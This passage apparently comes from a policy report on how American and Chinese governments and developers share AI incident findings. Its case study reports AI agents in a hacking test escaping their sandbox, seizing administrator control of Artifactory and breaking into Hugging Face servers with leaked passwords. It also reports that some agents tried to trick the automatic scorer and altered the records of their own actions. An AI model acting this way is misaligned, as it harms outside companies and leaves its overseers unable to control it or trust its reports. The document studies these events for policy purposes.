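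On 26 May, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. The company took Artifactory offline, reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests the next day.

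By 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they used leaked passwords and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of a server to administering several clusters of machines. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out some of it. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual hacking safeguards to measure their full ability.

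Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it did not send the stolen passwords in the records outside the company. The disclosure did not name the commercial models, but according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that they were American.

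### Who learned of the intrusion, and when

For a week after the intrusion ended, neither company knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Both companies' accounts agree on the main dates:

- *16 July.* Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has reported it to law enforcement. It does not know whose model was behind the attack.
- *17 July.* OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data.
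- *19 July.* A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own network. Its staff see no connection to Hugging Face.
- *20 July.* OpenAI finds Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored, and gets in touch again. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them, and the companies realise that they may be investigating the same attack.
- *21 July.* OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

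Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) identifies the 20 July exchange as the moment OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying the FBI heard of the attack before OpenAI noticed its agents' activity, which fits these dates.

The US government learned of OpenAI's role quickly, though exactly when is unclear. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was briefed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. OpenAI also notified the operators of other online services where its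 agents had used leaked passwords.

OpenAI may not have been legally required to report this incident. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Most of the reporting duties apply only after physical injury or enormous damage. The remaining duty applies only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and they doubted that the incident met every part of that test.

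Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face is known to have told any Chinese developer or body before its public announcement. Hugging Face promised feedback to the providers whose models had refused to help, but it had no need to contact Z.ai, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without Z.ai knowing. Z.ai probably found out from Hugging Face's announcement or the news.

By 23 July, Chinese readers could learn of the attack from TechNode (2026), an outlet that covers Chinese technology, whose report focused mainly on Z.ai's model. On 29 August, three days after OpenAI's full report, the newspaper of China's science ministry published its own account. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found that this account drew heavily on the published investigations and Western reporting. So a ministry could follow an American incident in some detail without receiving anything from the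 American government or OpenAI.

### Delay, detail and channel

| | ROME | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Before publication in December 2025; no date given | 11–13 July 2026, after warning signs from May |
| First public account | December 2025, by the developers | 16 July, by the victim; 21 July, by the developer |
| Coverage across the border | 7 March 2026 | 23 July or earlier |
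| Detail | Part of one section in a technical report | Reports of 23, 37 and 91 pages |
| Known private notices | None | Law enforcement, the White House, JFrog, operators of affected services |

Hugging Face, a separate company with its own reasons to warn its users, announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. As far as anyone knows, ROME harmed nobody outside Alibaba, so no one else could have announced that incident. The table therefore doesn't show that American developers are simply more open.

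The earlier events at OpenAI are a fairer comparison. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but OpenAI did not publicly describe the message board until ten weeks later, on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI might have taken longer, or never mentioned it, if the agents had not gone on to attack another company. Alibaba's researchers, by contrast, published without any known outside pressure.

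OpenAI's account was eventually much more detailed, but the detail came slowly and under pressure. Three days after the first statement, Helen Toner, who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, called for "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account. OpenAI's accompanying update consisted of seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026).

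Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders need answered after such an incident, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how the developer detected the problem, and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI answered most of these in its August report, sometimes to its own embarrassment. As Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the report does not include the exact prompt that the agents received. Alibaba's team explained fairly well how it detected the problem but said little about the other questions.

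Outside investigators made the largest difference. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, about 1,300 records of agents' work, including their private reasoning. In July OpenAI had said the models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained improperly. Some also altered the records of their own actions.

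After the first account, a sensible precaution was to hide the test answers better, but the second meant that developers also had to check whether their agents could tamper with the scoring or the logs. For five weeks, Chinese developers relying on OpenAI's public statements would have had the less useful explanation, as would most American developers. No outside group is known to have examined ROME's records, so a similar mistake in Alibaba's account would be hard to find.

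### What open publication achieves

Publication makes a finding available to every developer at once, including those that belong to no association and have no contacts abroad. Developers don't have to sign anything or reveal their interest to read it. *Let It Flow* and the American reports were free to read, and all contain lessons that a competent security team could apply.

Publication also lets outsiders check a finding and add to it. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, with asking many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack. A confidential exchange among a few companies would not have reached most of these people.

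A company's disclosure can still go unnoticed. In July 2026, KQED wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. ROME was a clear case of an agent reaching outside its sandbox, and Western outlets had covered it four months earlier. KQED may not have counted ROME as a frontier model, but it seems more likely that the reporter had not heard of it.

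The ROME report might also have been useful to OpenAI, though it is unclear whether anyone there had read it. The report warned, months before OpenAI's agents began probing Artifactory, that strange network traffic during training could be caused by the model itself. But OpenAI's staff had worked that out for themselves by 27 June and still let the test run, underestimating the danger despite their own evidence. Alibaba's paper might have made them more cautious, but it is hard to be confident of that.

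Open models can also help across the border, although sharing a model is different from sharing a finding. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argues that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of its best defence. This is a fair point about Hugging Face, but the company drew the narrower lesson that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines. Any sufficiently strong open model would do, whatever country it came from. The episode involved no cooperation with Z.ai, so it is weak evidence that American and Chinese companies could exchange confidential warnings.

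### What publication cannot carry

Publishing some findings immediately would help attackers. When OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, OpenAI told the program's developer, JFrog, before naming the program publicly. OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026) described the program without naming it, and the company added the name a week later. By then, according to Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), JFrog had released a new version whose notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. Hugging Face also fixed the flaws in its own systems before it explained them.

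This practice of telling the maker first and the public later is standard in software security. It works across borders because one maker can repair the program for everyone. A Chinese company that runs Artifactory can install the new version without speaking to OpenAI. But when a jailbreak defeats several companies' models, there is no single maker to notify, and each developer may need weeks to find a defence. If the models are open, nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Developers would have to warn one another in private, as the Forum's members do.

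The best evidence about an incident is often too sensitive to publish. The agents' full records could contain attack methods and other people's passwords, and they would show how OpenAI's models reason, which would help competitors copy them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood see the records because it trusted them to keep most of the material private. In its August report, OpenAI also identified one affected company only as "Organization 1". That protects the company, but a reader who runs a similar service cannot tell whether to look for the same problem.

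Other findings would mainly embarrass the developer. Alibaba's researchers acknowledged that the mining exposed them to legal and reputational risk. They published anyway, in a paper that promoted their training system and presented the incident as a problem they were already working on. A company has much less reason to publish a problem it cannot fix. Arnold and Llerena add that under voluntary reporting, the companies that disclose the most also attract the most scrutiny. The public record in both countries therefore probably overrepresents solved problems.

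Publication can also be too slow or too vague to help during an incident. OpenAI read Hugging Face's announcement and asked about its own data, but did not recognise the work of its agents. It made the connection three days later, when the two companies privately compared passwords and server names. If the agents had broken into a Chinese hosting platform, the platform's engineers could have published the same announcement, but someone would still have had to make that comparison. The comparison was easy for OpenAI because it was already a customer of Hugging Face and both were American companies. An American developer and a Chinese platform would often have neither advantage.

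## The US–China government channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In principle, it could connect American and Chinese developers that have no direct contact. But the governments' public statements do not give companies or industry bodies a role, or specify which incidents count or who would respond to a warning.

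### Talks from 2024 to September 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) credits that meeting with an agreement later that year on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

The two governments agreed to resume their dialogue on AI when Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement on 19 May. Washington was slower to issue a written statement, and *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, found no similar American statement. But the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called future talks on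 "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. He wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks.

On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads on economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how the system would work.

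Twelve days before the meeting, three US agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless. The meeting still took place, so the dispute over distillation, which makes the Frontier Model Forum an awkward partner for Chinese developers, has not stopped the two governments from discussing incidents.

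Trade officials now run these talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. A commentary from Fudan University's centre for AI governance contrasts this with the 2024 round, which both sides treated as a matter for diplomacy and science. According to the commentary, the talks moved to the trade teams because those teams already talk often and have stable contacts.

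That helps a warning system, because the official who receives a warning may already know the one who sends it. But the US Treasury and China's commerce ministry do not test AI models, so other agencies would have to explain an incident to them. Trade teams are also used to bargaining, so a warning that arrived during a tariff negotiation could look like part of it.

### The American and Chinese announcements

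Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published one in a long list of results from the visit. China confirmed the agreement on 26 September.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the short passages in which each government described the dialogue and the channel. The two passages are similar enough that negotiators probably agreed on a common text and then edited it.

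| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence (SI)" | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on establishing it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

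The most visible difference is in what the two governments call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that both leaders had agreed to replace it with "super intelligence". The Chinese government continued to write "AI". The White House almost certainly meant the new term to cover today's models, since Bessent uses it for models that companies are testing and releasing now. In most technical writing, however, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, a definition that might exclude incidents with today's models.

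A more important difference is between the agreed text and the proposal Bessent described five days earlier. He spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, but neither government's text includes that condition. The negotiators may have wanted a broader channel, or they may have postponed deciding whether to limit it.

Chinese state media have read the agreement broadly. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the healthy development of AI worldwide, lists false information, privacy leaks and algorithmic discrimination among the risks, alongside malicious use. It suggests that the two countries could share experience, assess risks jointly and discuss how to handle sudden dangers. The commentary does not bind the Chinese government, but the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so the two sides could easily open a channel with different ideas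 of which incidents it covers. If the US then did not report a large privacy leak because it thought the leak did not qualify, China might suspect concealment.

Two Chinese scholars publicly proposed something similar to the channel in May, so the idea is not purely American. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wanted ways to communicate about AI incidents, partly because one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed mutual exchange on incident reporting and early warning, on the condition that the United States did not define the framework alone. At a press briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the arrangement reflected Washington's preference for a narrow focus on safety and for alerts between particular parties. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) quotes the question in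 full.

The two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have not explained which line they would use for an incident involving a military AI system.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, and said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

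The exchange on testing would be closer than the alerts to what the Forum's members do. It would also be easier to start, because testing methods are less secret than incidents and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses British testing software. But the Chinese government has not publicly confirmed that testing is on the agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found neither testing nor alerts in China's public summary of the September agreement.

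Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the APEC summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting despite fresh friction over American restrictions on AI chips. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military AI decisions. This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military operations. How far is uncertain, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

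China's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more closely on AI security risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is only a call for what the two countries should do, and it does not single out weapons. According to the same account, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", so Chinese state media are willing to use the American term when they report his words.

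Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's reported remarks on CNBC mentions the incident channel, so Shenzhen produced no visible progress on warnings. It did produce a principle about military AI, at least in the American version.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue itself has met since New York. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a date for the session due in November, and they do not seem to have announced a separate session since. Officials may have met without publicity, the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or the session may not have taken place on time. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

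### The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The two governments disagree about whether a bilateral channel should lead to anything larger. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported the dialogue in September but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Beijing wants to keep talking to Washington but considers the United Nations the main forum, as foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said at the September briefing (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

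China also launched an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. An organisation with many member states could pass a warning to countries that the bilateral channel leaves out, including those whose hospitals and power companies run American or Chinese models. But American officials who reject global governance of AI are unlikely to send sensitive findings to an organisation that China founded. The bilateral channel is the only arrangement that both countries have accepted for incidents that involve them both.

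Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both called at the United Nations for shared alerts about AI incidents. Their support matters because their companies would be among the main sources of American findings. But their speeches do not commit either company to send Beijing anything, and Amodei has also written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world.

### What officials have not explained

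| Question | What officials have said publicly | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Threats to national security, in the US proposal; "serious" incidents, in Bessent's speech | A definition, examples or a threshold |
| Whose models? | Each government would warn about its own country's models, in Bessent's description | Whether a government may also use the channel to report harm from the other country's models |
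| Who staffs each end? | Nothing, though trade officials negotiated it | The agencies, the contact points and their hours |
| How fast must a warning go? | Promptly | Any deadline |
| What does the receiver do? | Nothing | Whether it must reply, investigate, keep the warning secret or pass it to companies |
| Is the channel open? | The two sides have agreed to establish it | A start date, a test or a first use |

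Of these, the threshold matters most, because without one each government will decide alone whether the other needs to know. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

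In a case from June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to China's government, Chinese security officials would probably have suspected American intelligence. A short message from Washington saying that a company's test had gone wrong and the company had stopped it could have calmed them without revealing anything technical. The channel would be most useful in a case like this, if China believed the message.

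Bessent's formula has a gap for open models. If each government warns only about its own country's models, Beijing would have to report serious harm from GLM-5.3 or Kimi, but the developers of these models cannot see what people do with them. If criminals in a third country used GLM-5.3 to attack an American hospital, the hospital would know first, and Z.ai might never find out. Bessent said in November that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. A channel for such cases would have to carry questions and complaints from the victim's side as well as warnings from the developer's.

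Even a good definition would be of little use if nobody answered when the other side used the channel. Lim and Kok note that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told them that the new channel would need named contact points, a scheme for classifying incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks that with these it could help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, even if they do not trust each other. The governments could set out all three in a few pages and publish the classification scheme without revealing secrets.

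### How a company's finding would enter the channel

Governments usually learn that a model has become dangerous from a developer who notices something in training or testing, or from a victim who notices an intrusion. No published text describes this first step of telling an official.

On the American side, the Commerce Department's CAISI is best placed to check a finding, since it already deals with several developers and has tested Chinese models. The Treasury leads the talks with China and might send the warning, but it would depend on CAISI or the intelligence agencies for the technical judgment. The Forum's agreement does not give it the job of passing findings to the government, so a member that wanted Beijing to know about a finding would do better to report it directly to CAISI.

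In practice, American companies have used whatever contacts they had. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI spoke to law enforcement and other authorities, and Kratsios was briefed. An official who wanted to warn China that week would have had to gather the facts from several offices and then find out which of them was allowed to give the warning.

On the Chinese side more agencies have a claim to be involved, and their roles overlap:

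- The commerce ministry takes part in the talks but has no known ability to evaluate models.
- The industry ministry, MIIT, runs the vulnerability database to which AI providers report flaws. Its institute CAICT tests models and knows the developers through the AIIA.
- The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversees the national emergency response centre for computer networks.
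- CnAISDA, the network of research institutions, can find an expert to interpret a foreign warning but has no right to companies' findings.

CAICT looks like the strongest candidate to check a Chinese finding, but its report would have to pass from MIIT to whoever speaks to the Americans. Vice-premier He Lifeng could tell the ministries to cooperate because he outranks them. Without an instruction from someone at his level, each office that handles the report may delay it or remove details, especially if it embarrasses a leading Chinese company.

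Some developers have promised to inform their home governments, either through the Seoul commitments' clause on home governments or, in Z.ai's case, through a stated policy of notifying a regulator. In principle, Z.ai could report a finding to a Chinese regulator, the Chinese government could send it to Washington through the channel, and Washington could pass it on to OpenAI. But DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Seoul commitments, and no known law or agreement connects the regulator to the channel.

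Industry bodies have no official role in this channel. Neither government's September text mentions them, and neither do the published accounts of Bessent's speech. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key missing element.

The industry bodies might be more useful for distributing warnings that their governments receive. Suppose Washington warned Beijing that a new kind of agent tends to take over administrators' accounts. The warning would protect people in China only if it reached the engineers at Alibaba, Tencent and the other developers. The AIIA promised during the OpenClaw episode to pass risk warnings to its members, and it could send this one out the same day. The Forum could do the same for its six members with a warning from China. Neither body would have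 to reveal its members' secrets, so this would be much easier than collecting findings. But the governments would need to agree beforehand on what a recipient may pass on.

The Asia Society, an American non-profit that works on relations with Asia, argues that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the result is "a channel rather than a process". It is right about thresholds but a little too pessimistic about evaluation, because CAISI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can all test models, and CAISI has tested Chinese ones. The two countries have not decided which agency would check an incident, and neither has a way to trust the other's results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that do not reveal sensitive details. A joint exercise with an invented incident would be one such exchange. It would take few resources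 and quickly show each side where its own reporting fails.

ROME's cryptocurrency mining, one of the two incidents in the previous section, harmed nobody outside Alibaba as far as anyone knows, so it would probably not have counted as a threat to national security. Beijing would have had no reason to report it through the channel, although the lesson was useful to every developer that trains agents.

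The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified as a serious incident. But nobody knew that an American model was responsible until 20 July, and OpenAI announced it the next day, so an official warning could have reached Beijing at most about a day before the public announcement. A warning in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet, would have given Chinese developers ten weeks' notice of the agents' message board. At that point, though, the agents had not yet broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI did not think the problem serious enough to stop its tests permanently. A channel for serious incidents would not have covered the problem in May unless its threshold included near misses.

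## Laws that restrict sharing in both countries

Neither the United States nor China is known to have a law specifically about sharing AI safety findings. Both have broader laws on exports, competition, software flaws and secrets that cover some findings. Most of these laws don't restrict published material, but they do restrict private exchanges of technical detail, such as those among Frontier Model Forum members.

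### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which nobody may transfer items covered by American export rules without a licence. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so listings tend to last.

BIS added Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, accusing them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). On 25 March, it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a founding member of CnAISDA. BIS said that BAAI had acquired or tried to acquire American items in support of military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence (*Additions to the Entity List*,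 2025). BAAI called the decision unjustified, saying that its research was open to the public and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

An exporter needs a licence to send Zhipu or BAAI any item subject to the US export rules, however harmless, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The listing restricts only what goes to the two organisations, so an American company may still talk to them, download their models and receive their findings. It may need a licence to send something technical back. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) expected the listing to harm cooperation. The listing probably also discourages legal exchanges, because few company lawyers will spend time on a message to a listed organisation.

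Zhipu is one of several listed developers among the AIIA's members. The United States listed Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime in 2019 and 360 in 2020, so at least six of the 17 companies that first signed the AIIA's commitments belong to listed groups. An American company therefore could not safely send controlled details to the AIIA for distribution to all its members.

DeepSeek's position is less stable. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 a US interagency panel had approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. If the administration goes ahead, an agreement to exchange findings with DeepSeek could immediately become mostly unusable.

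The treatment of subsidiaries is also uncertain. A September 2025 rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### What counts as a transfer

The Export Administration Regulations define an export broadly. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the term covers sending an item out of the country in any manner and revealing technology to a foreign national inside the United States. A company can "release" technology by talking or writing to a foreigner anywhere in the world, so an email to Beijing or a slide at a closed meeting in Shanghai would count.

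The rules define technology narrowly, as information necessary to develop, produce, operate, install, maintain or repair an item. Other information is not subject to them. A warning that agents in training may attack the network they run on does not enable anyone to build or operate anything, so it can probably be shared even with Zhipu. An account of how the developer trained the agent, or built the safeguard that stopped it, probably counts as technology.

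A jailbreak is harder to classify. A strict official could call it information for operating the model, because it explains how to make a finished model misbehave. A company could reply that misusing a model does not require the developer's technology, since outsiders regularly discover jailbreaks. BIS is not known to have ruled on this. Meserole's request to Congress for guidance on export control suggests that the Forum's lawyers do not consider such questions settled.

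Older cybersecurity rules make some sharing easier. The American control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", but it exempts vulnerability disclosure and incident response when the information goes to the people responsible for fixing the problem. The exemption lifts only that control. The information may still be subject to the regulations in general, and if it is, sending it to a listed recipient requires a licence.

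When BIS added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, it issued a temporary licence that included permission to tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its products. BIS kept a narrow version of that permission after the licence expired in 2020. The entries for Zhipu and BAAI contain no such exception. An American researcher therefore has clearer permission to tell Huawei about a vulnerability in its network equipment than to tell Zhipu about one in GLM-5.3. BIS could fix this by adding a short exception to the Zhipu and BAAI entries.

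The rules still apply when a finding is sent through a third country. If OpenAI gave controlled details to Britain's AI Security Institute and the institute passed them to BAAI, the second transfer would be a "reexport", which is subject to the same licence requirement. The rules are much looser for companies that are not on the list, such as Alibaba. They can usually receive technology that is not on the control list without a licence, though the exporter must still check who will use it and for what.

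Findings about weapons need separate care. The State Department controls military technical data, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have their own nuclear rules, and Americans may not assist chemical or biological weapons programmes anywhere. A model's score on a virology test does not alone reveal a method, but the test questions, the model's best answers and a corrected laboratory protocol might be controlled for any Chinese recipient, listed or not.

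A developer that is unsure whether it can legally share something can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. This works for planning a regular exchange, but it is little use to an engineer who needs to warn a Chinese counterpart about a dangerous flaw within days. The penalties also discourage guessing, since a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Published findings and the problem with confidentiality

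Publishing information removes nearly all of these difficulties. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information is no longer subject to the export rules once anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough, as is presenting it at a conference that interested members of the public can generally attend. Zhipu can therefore read OpenAI's report on the attack on Hugging Face like anyone else. CnAISDA's live-broadcast launch in Paris would probably qualify as an open event, but its closed-door dialogue in Shanghai would not.

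Research results that a company intends to publish are also exempt if they come from the kind of research that scientists ordinarily share. If the company later decides to keep them proprietary, BIS treats them as subject to the rules again.

An American developer can legally post a jailbreak on its website, where anyone can read it, including Zhipu and criminals. But it may need a licence to send Zhipu the same text in confidence a month earlier so that Zhipu can prepare a defence, and BIS will probably refuse that licence. The law therefore places the fewest restrictions on publication, even though that is the most dangerous way to share this kind of finding.

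Two exemptions loosen these restrictions slightly. The first lets a researcher send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or scientists doing fundamental research, if the aim is to make it public. A company that planned to publish a jailbreak after 90 days might try to use this exemption to warn a rival early, but the rival's security team is not a journal reviewer, and no public ruling covers such a case. The second lets American experts share technology with listed organisations to develop a standard that will be published, provided the technology is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons or not at all. This would probably cover joint work with Zhipu on a severity scale for jailbreaks or a common classification of incidents, but it would not cover sharing information about the incidents themselves.

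### Antitrust law and the slowdown lawsuit

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may exchange information, but a court can examine what they exchanged and how it affected competition. Exchanges about prices and future product plans carry the most legal risk. A description of a jailbreak reveals little about either, but a message that a company will hold back its next model until it has fixed the jailbreak discloses some of its product plans.

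In the United States, sharing ordinary cybersecurity information carries fairly low antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress added an explicit exemption in 2015, but the law was temporary. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress later revived it for a limited time. Neither measure was written with AI models in mind. Technical signs of a break-in fit them well, but a finding that a model has learned to deceive its testers may not.

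A lawsuit filed in September 2026 disputes how far AI companies may legally cooperate. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

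The claim concerns the pace of development, which Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* also treats as central to the case. The plaintiffs can win without showing that sharing a jailbreak is illegal, and their victory would not make it illegal. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, only to competitors settling the matter among themselves.

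Amodei foresaw this problem in his essay and wanted the government to mediate discussions between laboratories, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption before starting work. The Forum's members have shared information about vulnerabilities since 2025 under their own antitrust safeguards, without any known waiver, which supports Altman's view. But a joint promise to delay a model is much closer to an agreement to limit output, so Amodei's caution seems justified in that case.

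American antitrust law can also apply to foreign companies whose conduct affects American customers. If Anthropic and Z.ai exchanged warnings about their models' hacking ability, the antitrust risk would be about the same as between two American companies. If they agreed not to release models above a certain capability level, they could face the same kind of lawsuit. An antitrust waiver would help with that but would not remove the need for an export licence.

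### China's rules on software vulnerabilities

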